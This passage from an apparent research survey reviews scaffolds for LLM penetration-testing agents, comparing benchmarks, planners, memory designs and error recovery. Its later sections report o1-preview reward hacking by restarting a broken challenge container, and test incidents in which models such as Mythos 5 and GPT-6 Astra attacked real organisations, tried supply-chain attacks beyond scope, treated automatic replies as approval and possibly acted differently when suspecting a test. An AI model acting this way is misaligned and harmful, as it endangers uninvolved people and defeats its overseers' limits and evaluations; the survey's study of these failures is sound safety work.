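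PlayerTwo was the only one of the 13 machines that v2 never compromised. It uses a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service and began sending it test inputs, but three attempts failed. The model couldn't estimate how many steps remained, so it gave a high figure, and the scaffold dropped the branch. Under the published formula, the scaffold should have done this only if the context window was already about two-thirds full.

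Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot distinguish a difficult but workable route from a new one that requires invention. Both produce repeated failures, distant goals and weak evidence. When a protocol is undocumented, an agent can expect three failures even on the right route, so, as the earlier calculation showed, those failures are almost no reason to abandon it.

The success rate adds to the problem because it counts results, not what the agent learned from them. A rejected test input can reveal part of how a protocol works, so a human investigator might consider it progress, but it can count as another failure in the index. A strict limit of three would also have stopped the agent that needed 28 attempts to crash its target with a malformed image. Stopping is useful only if the agent has something better to try, and on PlayerTwo, attacking the protocol was the way to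 gain access.

### How well the claims hold up

Deng and colleagues designed v2, chose the competing systems and ran the comparison themselves, using each competitor's default settings and own tools. With GPT-5.2, v2 solved 85% of the XBOW challenges and the best competitor solved 61%. Better tools added 14 points in the ablation, so they could account for more than half of that 24-point gap. Better tools are a less likely explanation for v2's lead on GOAD, where it compromised four machines and the competitors compromised at most two.

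Some of the scores are the best of three trials, although the caption of the results table labels them all as averages. This matters little for the comparison with the older systems, because on XBOW v2's highest score was 91% as a best-of-three result and 89% as an average, compared with 61% and 59% for the best competitor. The paper also reports that v2 compromised the same four GOAD machines in all three trials.

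The paper says the survey behind its design analyses 28 systems, but only 10 met the inclusion criteria, and the researchers ran five of those. The 18 excluded systems only detected vulnerabilities, were commercial products without published details, or weren't designed for exploitation. The paper's claim that existing systems lack difficulty estimates therefore rests on far fewer than 28 systems.

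General-purpose coding agents, which the comparison left out, pose a stronger challenge. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex on XBOW with GPT-5.2 and no security-specific additions. It solved an average of 79.8% of the challenges over two passes, far above the 54% that Deng and colleagues' command-line version achieved with the same model family. Dhakal and colleagues put v2's lead over Codex at 5.2 points using v2's best score of 85%, but the lead is about 3 points using v2's average of 83%.

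Codex solved 88.5% of the challenges in at least one of its two passes. As on OpenAI's cyber ranges, starting over partly made up for poor recovery within a run. But it is expensive, because failed runs with GPT-5.2 cost nearly six times as much on average as successful ones. Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun v2, and they had to repair about 40 of the challenges, so the margin of a few points is uncertain. XBOW is also a weak test of knowing when to switch, because its attacks are short.

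*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a larger comparison on challenges taken from XBOW. Two coding agents with minimal instructions scored higher than most of the 13 specialised open-source systems. A specialised planner therefore has to beat a good general-purpose agent before its results can be credited to its design.

Li and colleagues tested a system they identify as PentestGPT v2 on ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026. It completed 36.2% of subtasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a limit of 20 million tokens per machine. Anthropic's Claude Code completed 34.2%, and the researchers' own system, MazeRunner, completed 47.7%. PentestGPT v2 completed 3 more of the 149 subtasks than Claude Code overall, and on one machine it led by more than 3.

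The logs also look very different from the search Deng and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues found that v2 often repeated failed attempts. On one machine, they classified 281 of its 390 commands as invalid, a category that includes redundant scans and persistent use of failing exploits. Thirteen of its 19 unsuccessful runs, across two models, included a planning error, which they define as pursuing a wrong route without recovering. In only two runs did it abandon a workable route too early. If this was the system from the paper, its index was not very effective at getting it out of dead ends.

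The new tests may have assessed the public software fairly without testing the difficulty index. Deng and colleagues describe a single agent with such an index, while Li and colleagues describe a system built on Claude Code that creates sub-agents as needed. In Help Net Security's account of the August 2026 public release, Claude Code or Codex works through fixed stages. Neither that account nor Lovelace and colleagues' description of the project's framework from July mentions an index.

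Li and colleagues also argue that PentestGPT v2's original scores were too high because the agent could find solutions online. Deng and colleagues excluded walkthroughs from its knowledge base, but an agent with web access could still find one. The same doubt applies to their most impressive result, from a live Hack The Box competition between May and August 2025. V2 completed 10 of 13 newly released machines and ranked among the top 100 of 8,036 participants. Official solutions weren't available during the competition, but unofficial ones may have been.

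In MazeRunner, a separate model reviews the record after each failure and decides whether the route was wrong, the agent carried it out badly, or a prerequisite was missing. The agent can then switch routes, fix the attempt or obtain the prerequisite. On five machines, removing the reviewer lowered the share of completed subtasks from 73.5% to 51.5% and increased token use by more than 80%. Li and colleagues chose those five because the complete system had already gained access to them, which probably exaggerates the difference. Even with the reviewer, MazeRunner abandoned a workable route in 4 of its 17 unsuccessful runs, compared with 2 of 19 for the system they tested as v2.

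## Which other parts of a scaffold help agents recover

A difficulty estimate mainly helps an agent decide when to abandon a route, but agents also fail for other reasons. An agent that has forgotten an earlier scan needs a better memory, and one that keeps writing malformed commands may do better if ordinary software writes them. Researchers have built scaffolds around each of these ideas, but few have tested one part while holding everything else constant, so the size of each part's effect is often uncertain.

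### Five additions to older agents

*From Capabilities to Performance*, a 2025 EMNLP paper, compares six agents on 14 practice targets. Three are the general chat models GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, each divide the work among several modules that all use GPT-4.

The researchers attribute 68% of looping and repetition, such as redoing completed scans and password checks, to instructions that never told the agent when a task was finished. Another 22% came from results that one module didn't share with the others, and 10% from a tendency to repeat familiar, "safe" steps. These shares may largely describe a single system, because AutoAttacker got stuck in a loop in 50% of cases and the other five agents never did. A separate category, which includes redundant scans by agents that had lost track of earlier findings, ranged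 from 3% for PenHeal to 18% for AutoAttacker.

Other failures were spread more evenly across the agents. All six initially overlooked the right password-guessing strategy 40% to 70% of the time. Syntax error rates ranged from 2% to 15%, and tool misuse rates from 5% to 20%. The researchers attribute 57% of malformed and invented commands to ambiguous instructions.

They then added five functions to the three modular systems, one at a time. The table gives the share of subtasks each system completed without additions, followed by the reported gains in percentage points.

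| Addition | Purpose | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | Keep results from earlier phases | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messaging | Pass results between modules | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Selective tool use | Block redundant actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | Reorder goals after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
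| Real-time monitoring | React to changes on the network | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

In all three columns, the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%, which would be very unlikely if each gain had been measured in a separate experiment. The gains look more like shares of each system's failures, divided among five causes and credited to the matching additions. If so, they suggest which function was missing when an agent failed, but not how many failures adding it would prevent.

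The paper also reports a much higher overall completion rate for plain GPT-4 (72.7%) than for any of the three modular systems, but only the chat models' rates are simple averages over seven categories of task. Averaging the modular systems' results the same way gives 73.3% for PenHeal and 68.6% for PentestGPT, so GPT-4 no longer leads PenHeal.

PenHeal also needed only 5 human interventions across the seven categories, compared with 23 for GPT-4 and 49 for AutoAttacker. The PenHeal paper attributes this to the system's division of roles and a component that supplies guidance when a step fails. These counts are better evidence than the table of gains that a scaffold can handle recovery that people would otherwise have to do.

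Every agent scored 0% on the real-time tasks, in which an attacker intercepts traffic between two other machines. An agent that sees a command's output only after the command finishes cannot react within a fraction of a second. However, several failures had little to do with speed. Agents chose techniques that the network's settings ruled out, and failed to recognise a login in captured traffic even when the password was readable. The researchers say real-time monitoring resolved the problem, but monitoring alone wouldn't correct mistakes like these.

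### Memory that agents use

Adding memory doesn't always help, because a system can manage it badly. In a larger comparison, Peng and colleagues ran 13 specialised systems twice on each of 22 web challenges, all with the same DeepSeek model. From the logs, they identified poor memory management as the main reason many of the systems failed.

Some systems discarded too much of their history. CHYing kept only the latest ten messages, and on complex challenges it repeated steps it had already tried. H-Pentest began summarising its history at 6,400 tokens, often before the agent had followed up an early clue.

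Other scaffolds kept information that the agent rarely used. Tinyctfer, which runs on Claude Code, lets the model write and read notes. The model wrote them often, but the researchers found only two runs in which it read them. In one, it was summarising its work in the final round, and in the other, it repeatedly tried the wrong attack because of what the notes said. SickHackShark avoids the problem of unread notes by showing them to the model every round. On a challenge that required combining several flaws, this kept an early discovery available until the agent needed it.

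A scaffold's memory also has to record why an attempt failed. When a website rejected one of Tinyctfer's inputs, the scaffold recorded only that the site had blocked it. Claude Code with simple instructions kept the site's full reply, which named the text it wouldn't accept. Tinyctfer had in effect made an explicit error nearly silent. In another system, the agent running the commands returned so little information about failures that the planning agent could propose almost the same task again.

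Stored knowledge from outside the run can also hurt an agent's performance. Cruiser solved a challenge in seven more of its 44 runs after Peng and colleagues removed its knowledge base, because examples of common passwords had narrowed its guesses and left it stuck at simple login pages. The effect was small for most systems. LuaN1ao's score rose from 83 to 90 without its knowledge base, but that is a difference of two successes.

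Most of these explanations come from reading logs rather than from removing one component and rerunning the system. External memory raised the scores in the ablation of PentestGPT v2, which is more direct evidence that a well-designed memory helps.

### A planner outside the model

An agent that remembers its results can still lack a consistent plan. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Claude Code tried two network scans that failed for lack of permissions. Repeating them with administrator rights would have worked, but the agent switched to more complicated scanning methods, checked the network ports in small batches and found the important one late. It later spent a long time configuring one attack tool, then suddenly left it to look at an unrelated script.

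The CheckMate system moves planning out of the language model. It uses classical planning, an older technique in which every action has explicit preconditions and effects. In the login example, trying a password requires knowing one and being able to reach the login service. The effect of a successful login is access to the machine, which is a precondition for searching its files.

CheckMate repeats four steps:

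1. The planner compares the known facts with the preconditions and lists every action that is currently possible.
2. A language model chooses one of these actions.
3. An agent, called the executor, carries it out using a prepared command with blanks for details such as the target's address.
4. A component called the perceptor turns the output into facts for the planner, using fixed rules where the output is structured and a language model where it isn't.

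Traditional planners need to know an action's effects before it runs. This is impossible for a scan, because its purpose is to find information the agent doesn't have. CheckMate fills in the effects after the action has run.

Before testing CheckMate, Wang and colleagues compared existing systems on 120 vulnerable applications. Unmodified Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 clearly beat all four specialised systems they ran, including PentestGPT. Claude Code often gained control of a target, while the specialised systems rarely got further than finding or writing an exploit. It also detected stalled commands, stopped them and tried something else. Google's coding agent and OpenAI's Codex, which ran the older o4-mini model, sometimes stayed on one command for long periods.

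Scaffolds can still matter. Sonnet 4.5, a good model, failed to confirm a specific exploitable weakness on any target when it ran in a coding agent other than Claude Code, which is itself a scaffold. Claude Code also failed to confirm any when it ran with o4-mini.

CheckMate did better still, gaining a command shell on the target in 88% of its attempts. Its success rates were more than 20% higher than Claude Code's. CheckMate succeeded in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code succeeded in all three runs on 75% of tasks. On 20 targets that both could solve, CheckMate took an average of 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost.

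Part of this advantage comes from avoiding errors rather than recovering from them. On the target where Claude Code's scans failed, CheckMate's prepared scan worked immediately, and CheckMate finished in 3 steps instead of 26. Its prepared actions also contain knowledge of specialised tools, so some of the improvement may not come from the planner.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by giving one version of Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 tool descriptions and having another update a structured plan after every command. CheckMate was still cheaper and faster than both. All of the versions could break in, so the comparison mainly measures efficiency and consistency, not whether an explicit planner enables attacks that would otherwise be impossible.

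The planner also depends on its facts being correct, but the published algorithm adds facts and never removes them. If the perceptor mistook a failed login for a successful one, the planner would keep choosing actions that required access the agent didn't have. The same would happen if a password worked at first and later expired. When the planner runs out of defined actions, it reports the target as unsolvable, even though an action nobody defined might solve it.

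### High-level tasks instead of commands

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) goes further and stops the model from writing attack commands. The model instead writes short programs that combine five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, raise privileges, search a machine for information and copy data out. Conventional software carries out each task. Supporting services record what the attacker knows about the network, work out possible attack paths and maintain connections to compromised machines.

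The researchers chose this design after studying how models failed with an ordinary command line and expert-written instructions. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the tasks those agents attempted were irrelevant to the attack. Of the relevant tasks, agents carried out 6% to 41% incorrectly. One faulty exploit could stop an agent reaching the machine from which it would have discovered the next weakness on the route.

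Singer and colleagues then tested both approaches on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, using Claude Sonnet 4 and five attempts per network. Incalmo captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 networks, while the command-line agent did so in 3. Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks.

An ablation on ten of the networks suggests that the high-level tasks were essential. Without them, Incalmo never succeeded with any of ten models. Those models still had 19 prepared low-level actions, so malformed commands are unlikely to be the main explanation. The models apparently couldn't combine small, correct actions into larger ones. When the researchers kept the high-level tasks but removed the model's access to the knowledge and attack-path services, Incalmo succeeded in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model.

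In another experiment, on three networks, agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced the conventional software that carried out the tasks. When agents replaced all of the software, the system failed in all three networks. When they replaced the software for only one task, the system could still succeed in all three, depending on which task it was. We would expect this if errors compound. However, each agent had at most ten interactions per task, which left little room to correct mistakes.

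Incalmo mostly removes the need for recovery instead of improving it, because its software selects and runs tested exploits, so the model doesn't have to repair badly written ones. The model still has to recover when its plan fails, and it sometimes does. In a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the first web server the model compromised was a dead end, so it moved to a second server, found login details there and used them to reach the databases.

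High-level tasks didn't prevent every failure of this kind. In one run, the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 broke into the same 15 web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes. In other runs, the model captured one target and stopped, although the attack-path service could have provided further routes. The three networks where Incalmo never succeeded required scans from both outside and inside. The model didn't seem to account for the possibility that scanning again from a newly compromised machine could reveal systems the first scan had missed.

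The approach works best when someone has anticipated the necessary steps. Singer and colleagues tested only known kinds of weakness, on networks without defenders. If the library contains no suitable exploit, a model limited to high-level tasks issues no commands that it could adjust, so it needs a more flexible agent to carry out the task and write the exploit.

### More agents or more fallbacks

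Scaffolds can also divide the work among several language-model agents. Bouchari and colleagues tested whether this helps by building three designs with GPT-5. The simplest had a single executor that did everything. The second added an evaluator, which reviewed each step before the executor ran it. The third also had a planner, which explored the website first and gave the others a plan. The researchers ran each design three times on 30 XBOW challenges whose official solutions are unpublished, and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5 once for comparison.

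| System | Challenges solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | 19 | one run only | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 |

The extra agents didn't increase the number of challenges that GPT-5 could solve, but they made its successes more repeatable. They also reduced the number of steps used, mostly because unsuccessful runs ended sooner. Successful runs took about 11 steps in all three designs, but without a planner, failing agents often continued to the 50-step limit. However, the full design took 926 seconds on average, compared with 337 for the executor alone.

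The executor's logs show what the planner was meant to prevent. In one successful run, the agent confirmed the flaw at step 9 and then tried six irrelevant requests before returning to it. In a failed run, it found a way past a website's filter by step 31 but never used it, and spent the remaining steps searching the site's images and other files for the flag. Losing this progress was a recovery failure even though no command had gone wrong.

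Claude Code, the general-purpose tool, did better per attempt than the equal totals suggest. It solved 63% of the challenges with only one attempt at each, while the full GPT-5 design succeeded in 59% of its individual runs. But Claude Code also used a different model and cost about twice as much per challenge, so the comparison can't show which scaffold is better.

All the systems failed on similar kinds of challenge, including those that needed a web browser. The hand-built designs failed on race conditions, where an attack depends on the precise timing of several requests, because they ran one command at a time. Claude Code could have run tasks in parallel but failed to identify the need to. Attacks that extract information piece by piece filled the context window until the agent's reasoning became inconsistent. Agents also missed flaws in an application's intended workflow because they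 kept looking for standard technical faults.

Bouchari and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that this common ceiling suggests fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. A browser would remove one of the obstacles, and the executor alone solved only 9 challenges with the older GPT-4.1. Codex with GPT-5.2 also did much better on the full XBOW set, although the 30 challenges selected here may be harder.

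The number of agents may matter less than whether the system has another idea to try when its first one fails. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, compared five arrangements of agents over 600 runs on 20 targets, with the same tools and budgets. A single agent that listed possible flaws and tested them in order confirmed the right one in 50.8% of runs, compared with 36.7% for a team that tested only its central planner's first choice. In most of the team's runs, the planner did not identify the right type of flaw, and the agents who checked its choice were not allowed to select another.

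Three agents working separately, each through its own list, did best, finding the flaw in 64.2% of runs. If their chances of success had been independent, three agents that each succeeded 50.8% of the time would have found it in 88% of runs. The much smaller gain suggests that they tended to fail on the same targets, as repeated attempts by one agent often do. Each confirmed flaw cost $0.143, compared with $0.058 for the single agent. The extra agents helped more when the system couldn't see the target's source code, adding 20 percentage points instead of 6.7, perhaps because choosing where to start took more guesswork.

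### Lasting help or temporary patches

These results may mean that scaffolds supply something that models lack. Incalmo is good evidence for this. Singer and colleagues tried ten models in it, including several small and older ones, and each succeeded in 6 to 9 of ten networks, while larger models with only a command line succeeded in 2. CheckMate's results also support this interpretation, since its planner improved on an agent that was already better than the specialised systems.

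Specialised scaffolds may instead compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 more than doubled the number of challenges that Bouchari and colleagues' executor could solve, while adding a planner and an evaluator to GPT-5 left the number unchanged. The strong results of general coding agents also fit this view, but those agents are scaffolds too, so their success is evidence only against security-specific designs.

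Stronger models can also benefit from more components than weaker ones do. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports tests of all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on tasks unrelated to hacking. When an eight-billion-parameter model answered questions, adding any component to the best combination lowered performance. With 70-billion-parameter models, additions tended to help, although some smaller combination always did at least as well as the full set. Tools provided most of the benefit overall, and planning lowered performance. Some components were harmful alone but useful in combination, so adding them one at a time to a single model can misrepresent their value.

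As models improve, they will probably need some parts of a scaffold less but still depend on others. Models that make fewer syntax errors need prepared commands less, and models that can keep track of long attacks have less need for a separate planner. But even a more capable model can't use a browser unless its scaffold provides one, and it can't recall the details of an error message that the scaffold has deleted. Independent checks and fallback routes should also remain useful as long as models make confident mistakes.

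Testing this properly would require running the same components with older and newer models on the same attacks. Bouchari and colleagues came close, but they tested GPT-4.1 only in the simplest design. The planner and evaluator made GPT-5 more consistent and lowered its costs but didn't help it solve more challenges, and the results can't show whether they would have helped GPT-4.1 solve more.

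## When the environment is not what the agent expected

A scaffold can help an agent remember, plan and repair its commands, but this is little use if the target isn't there. Test machines can fail to start, the one page that matters can be hard to find in an application, and defenders can set up decoys. The agent then has to stop repairing the step and check what exists, what responds and whether the task is still possible.

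### A challenge that failed to start

In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge that ran in a container, an isolated software package. The container failed to start, so the model had nothing to attack. The model explored the network, found the service that managed the containers and used it to start the challenge, which gave it an unintended route to the flag. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes the case, drawing on OpenAI's safety analysis.

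The model recovered from the error very well. It recognised that the fault lay outside the puzzle and dealt with it, whereas an agent that kept working on the puzzle would have got nowhere. But the test result was worthless, because capturing the flag was no longer evidence that the model could solve the challenge.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* calls the case a clear instance of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. It also says that the model had essentially escaped its testing environment, although OpenAI had isolated the network. "Escaped" seems too strong, since the model used a service it could already reach and nothing in the account suggests that it broke through a barrier.

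### Hidden weaknesses and decoy machines

More often, the environment works but what the agent needs is hidden. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that tests this in two settings. The first contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The second has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts from an entry point and tries to compromise as much as it can.

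The researchers tested six combinations of model and coding agent, allowing each up to 150 steps per web application and 500 per network. GPT-5.5 running in Codex did best in both settings. The table shows its average success rate over three runs at increasing levels of help.

| Help given to GPT-5.5 | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting address | 16.1% | 31.7% |
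| Where to look (vulnerable pages, or a map of the network) | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Also what is wrong there | 33.0% | 46.3% |

In the web applications, the agent's main difficulty was finding the right page. Knowing where to look doubled its success rate, while also knowing the type of flaw added less than a percentage point. In the networks, knowing about specific weaknesses made a difference, but having a map made almost none. An agent with a map still has to work out which machines are worth attacking.

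Liu and colleagues attribute most of the web failures to insufficient exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but 11% of those six interactions away. This failure is also silent, because an agent that never opens a page gets no sign that it missed one.

The results also varied a lot from run to run. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web vulnerabilities over its three runs, 17 of them more than once. Combined with its average score, these counts imply that it found only five in all three runs. The agent was able to recover from failed attacks, but didn't do so reliably. In one network, it failed to compromise a service with a standard attack tool in one attempt, but wrote its own exploit in another and succeeded.

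Only 43 of the 156 machines in the networks belonged to an intended attack path. The other 113 were decoys or supporting services. An agent that divided its 500 steps evenly among the machines would spend about 360 of them on decoys and supporting services. The researchers found that agents did waste many steps on these machines, although GPT-5.5 quickly dismissed several of them in one network.

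The agents could also miss useful information on a machine they had compromised. In one network, they needed to break into a company wiki and then search it for login details. No agent searched it systematically, and PentestGPT v2, which the researchers tried afterwards, also failed.

Some of the networks contained honeypots, which are decoy systems that record anyone who interacts with them. A honeypot is more deceptive than a machine with no weaknesses because it can respond as if an attack were working. Liu and colleagues report that agents triggered honeypots repeatedly, but they don't give a rate or show whether an agent that triggered one then learned to avoid them.

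The test conditions probably made this behaviour more common. The instructions told agents to work aggressively, keep moving and use as much of the budget as possible. They also warned that some entry points were decoys, but the score was the number of compromised machines, with no deduction for touching a honeypot. Agents had little reason to be careful, except in the few networks with a simulated defender.

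### Targets that shut down or broke

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which agents lost their target, or failed to get what they needed from it, and went on to attack real organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six such runs in three incidents. It later found a seventh run. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

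Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, explains what led to each incident. An internal research model lost its target partway through because the test automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accidentally creating a network address conflict. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the correct target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 left the intended environment early, before it had exhausted the alternatives.

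The research model and Opus 4.6 both detected that their targets were gone, but then wrongly treated whatever they could still reach as part of the exercise.

The research model did at least run a long series of checks on whether the internet it could see was real, and it concluded that it was inside a replica. Such checks don't help much if the agent interprets the evidence in favour of carrying on. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one item at a time, to a separate copy of the model, that copy judged 66% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had read only 31% of them that way.

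The research model eventually recognised that it was dealing with a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic considered this an encouraging sign because the model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic replayed that moment for the September assessment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation that the agents had simply believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion.

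An agent should sometimes give up when its target is missing, but it can do so only if the scaffold allows it. Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the abort command didn't work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

Anthropic replayed the research model's run with added instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay started from the discovery that the target was down, the model always quit within four turns. When it started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option to quit therefore seems to work best before the agent has put effort into another explanation.

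### The July 2026 incident at AISI

AISI's own tests produced a more serious case in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cyber range challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

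Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't fully independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

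Agents went out of scope partly because AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which made the task appear to have no solution within the permitted scope. But they also did so in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI doesn't say how many of the 10 runs were of each kind, so it is impossible to tell how much the misconfiguration raised the risk.

The agents also had unusual freedom. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told them to leave outside systems alone. The software developer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising under those conditions. Open access explains how the agents could reach real targets, but not why five models with the same access never attacked any. If those five had behaved like Mythos 5, about nine of their 44 runs would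 have gone out of scope.

AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It found no evidence that these events caused real-world harm. It also could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

AISI researchers later examined that last question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). They replayed the most serious run in a simulation and added up to 16 statements to the agent's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, although it usually said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Missing information therefore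 can't fully explain the attack.

Some of the model's arguments resemble a mistaken diagnosis. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the exercise had to be solvable and every other route was blocked, so attacking the maintainer must be the intended solution. It is reasonable to assume that an ordinary CTF is solvable, but blocked routes can also mean that the test is broken or that the agent has missed something. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the argument is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the test.

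### When persistence leaves the permitted scope

The behaviour that testers want from an agent on a difficult range is hard to distinguish from what went wrong at AISI. In both cases, the agent keeps going after reaching a dead end, looks for something it hasn't tried and works through one obstacle after another. This persistence counts as recovery if the agent stays within the permitted scope and is a safety failure if it doesn't.

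Whether an agent stays within scope may depend on a single sentence in its prompt. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 simulated challenges, most of which begin with a summary of failed attempts. One summary covers more than 19 hours without any access to the target. Other models simulated all the responses to the agent's commands, so no command reached a real system. On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked bad behaviour, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

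Clear limits had a similar effect on Opus 4.7. When Anthropic replayed the model's attack with extra evidence that the company was real, the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system barely changed, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the share to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero.

Such instructions can lose their effect, however. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful step, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This drop fits Li and colleagues' explanation of why agents persist with failing routes.

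An agent that is unsure of its limits can also ask for permission, which is normally sensible. On the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra did so at least once in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, and the scaffold sent a standard message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. This was not a real reply to the agent's question, but in 44% of runs the agent treated it as approval, sometimes even after noting that the message was automatic.

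Better error recovery could make this problem worse, because a model that stops only when it hits a practical obstacle will go further once it can get past more of them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while the other four did so in at most 1%. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while the other models' reasoning was mainly about scope or harm.

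The percentages depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of AISI's runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In Anthropic's own simulation, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither set is a good estimate of how often agents would leave their scope in ordinary use.

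Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it received were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought no one would be hurt. Newer Claude models more often suspected that the test concerned their alignment, so their low rates may partly reflect caution about being observed.

Under an ordinary success rate, an agent that correctly concludes that a task has no permitted solution and stops scores zero, the same as one that gives up too early. Reaching the flag by a forbidden route earns full marks unless someone checks how the agent got there. AgentCyberRange gives no credit for access gained through the software that hosts the test, to guard against shortcuts like o1-preview's. AISI is adding checks that the intended route works, and Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a CTF with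 no solution in scope, where the correct response is to stop.

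## Known and unknown vulnerabilities as tests of adaptation

How much an agent has to adapt depends partly on what it knows about a target's weaknesses. A one-day vulnerability is publicly known but not yet fixed on the target, so an agent can start from a published description. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the software's maker and the public, so an agent has to guess where a flaw might be, test the guess and revise it if the test fails. This suggests measuring adaptation by comparing an agent's success rates on known and unknown flaws. If the rate is much higher on known flaws, the agent depends on having a description.

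Evaluators usually approximate the comparison between known and unknown vulnerabilities by running an agent twice on the same flaws, once with the public description and once without it. But the description gives the agent several pieces of information, including the flaw's location, so the difference in results may reflect more than adaptation.

### GPT-4 with and without descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) popularized the comparison between known and unknown vulnerabilities. A simple GPT-4 agent had five attempts at each of 15 real vulnerabilities, most of them in web applications. With the public descriptions, it exploited 13 (87%) at least once, but only 40% of individual attempts succeeded, so the 87% figure overstates its reliability. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models exploited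 nothing even with the descriptions.

Without a description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw for 5 of the 15 vulnerabilities but exploited only one of those five. At the 87% success rate it achieved with descriptions, it would have exploited about four of them, or about 27% of the 15. On this estimate, failing to find the flaw explains the drop from 87% to 27%, and problems after identification explain the remaining drop to 7%.

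The second drop is more relevant to error recovery, because the agent had a workable route and didn't complete it. However, it is based on only five flaws, and "identifying" a flaw may have meant only naming it among several possibilities, without any particular reason to believe in it. In one case without a description, the agent listed several possible kinds of attack and then pursued only one. The description may also have contained details that the agent needed for the exploit and hadn't worked out for itself.

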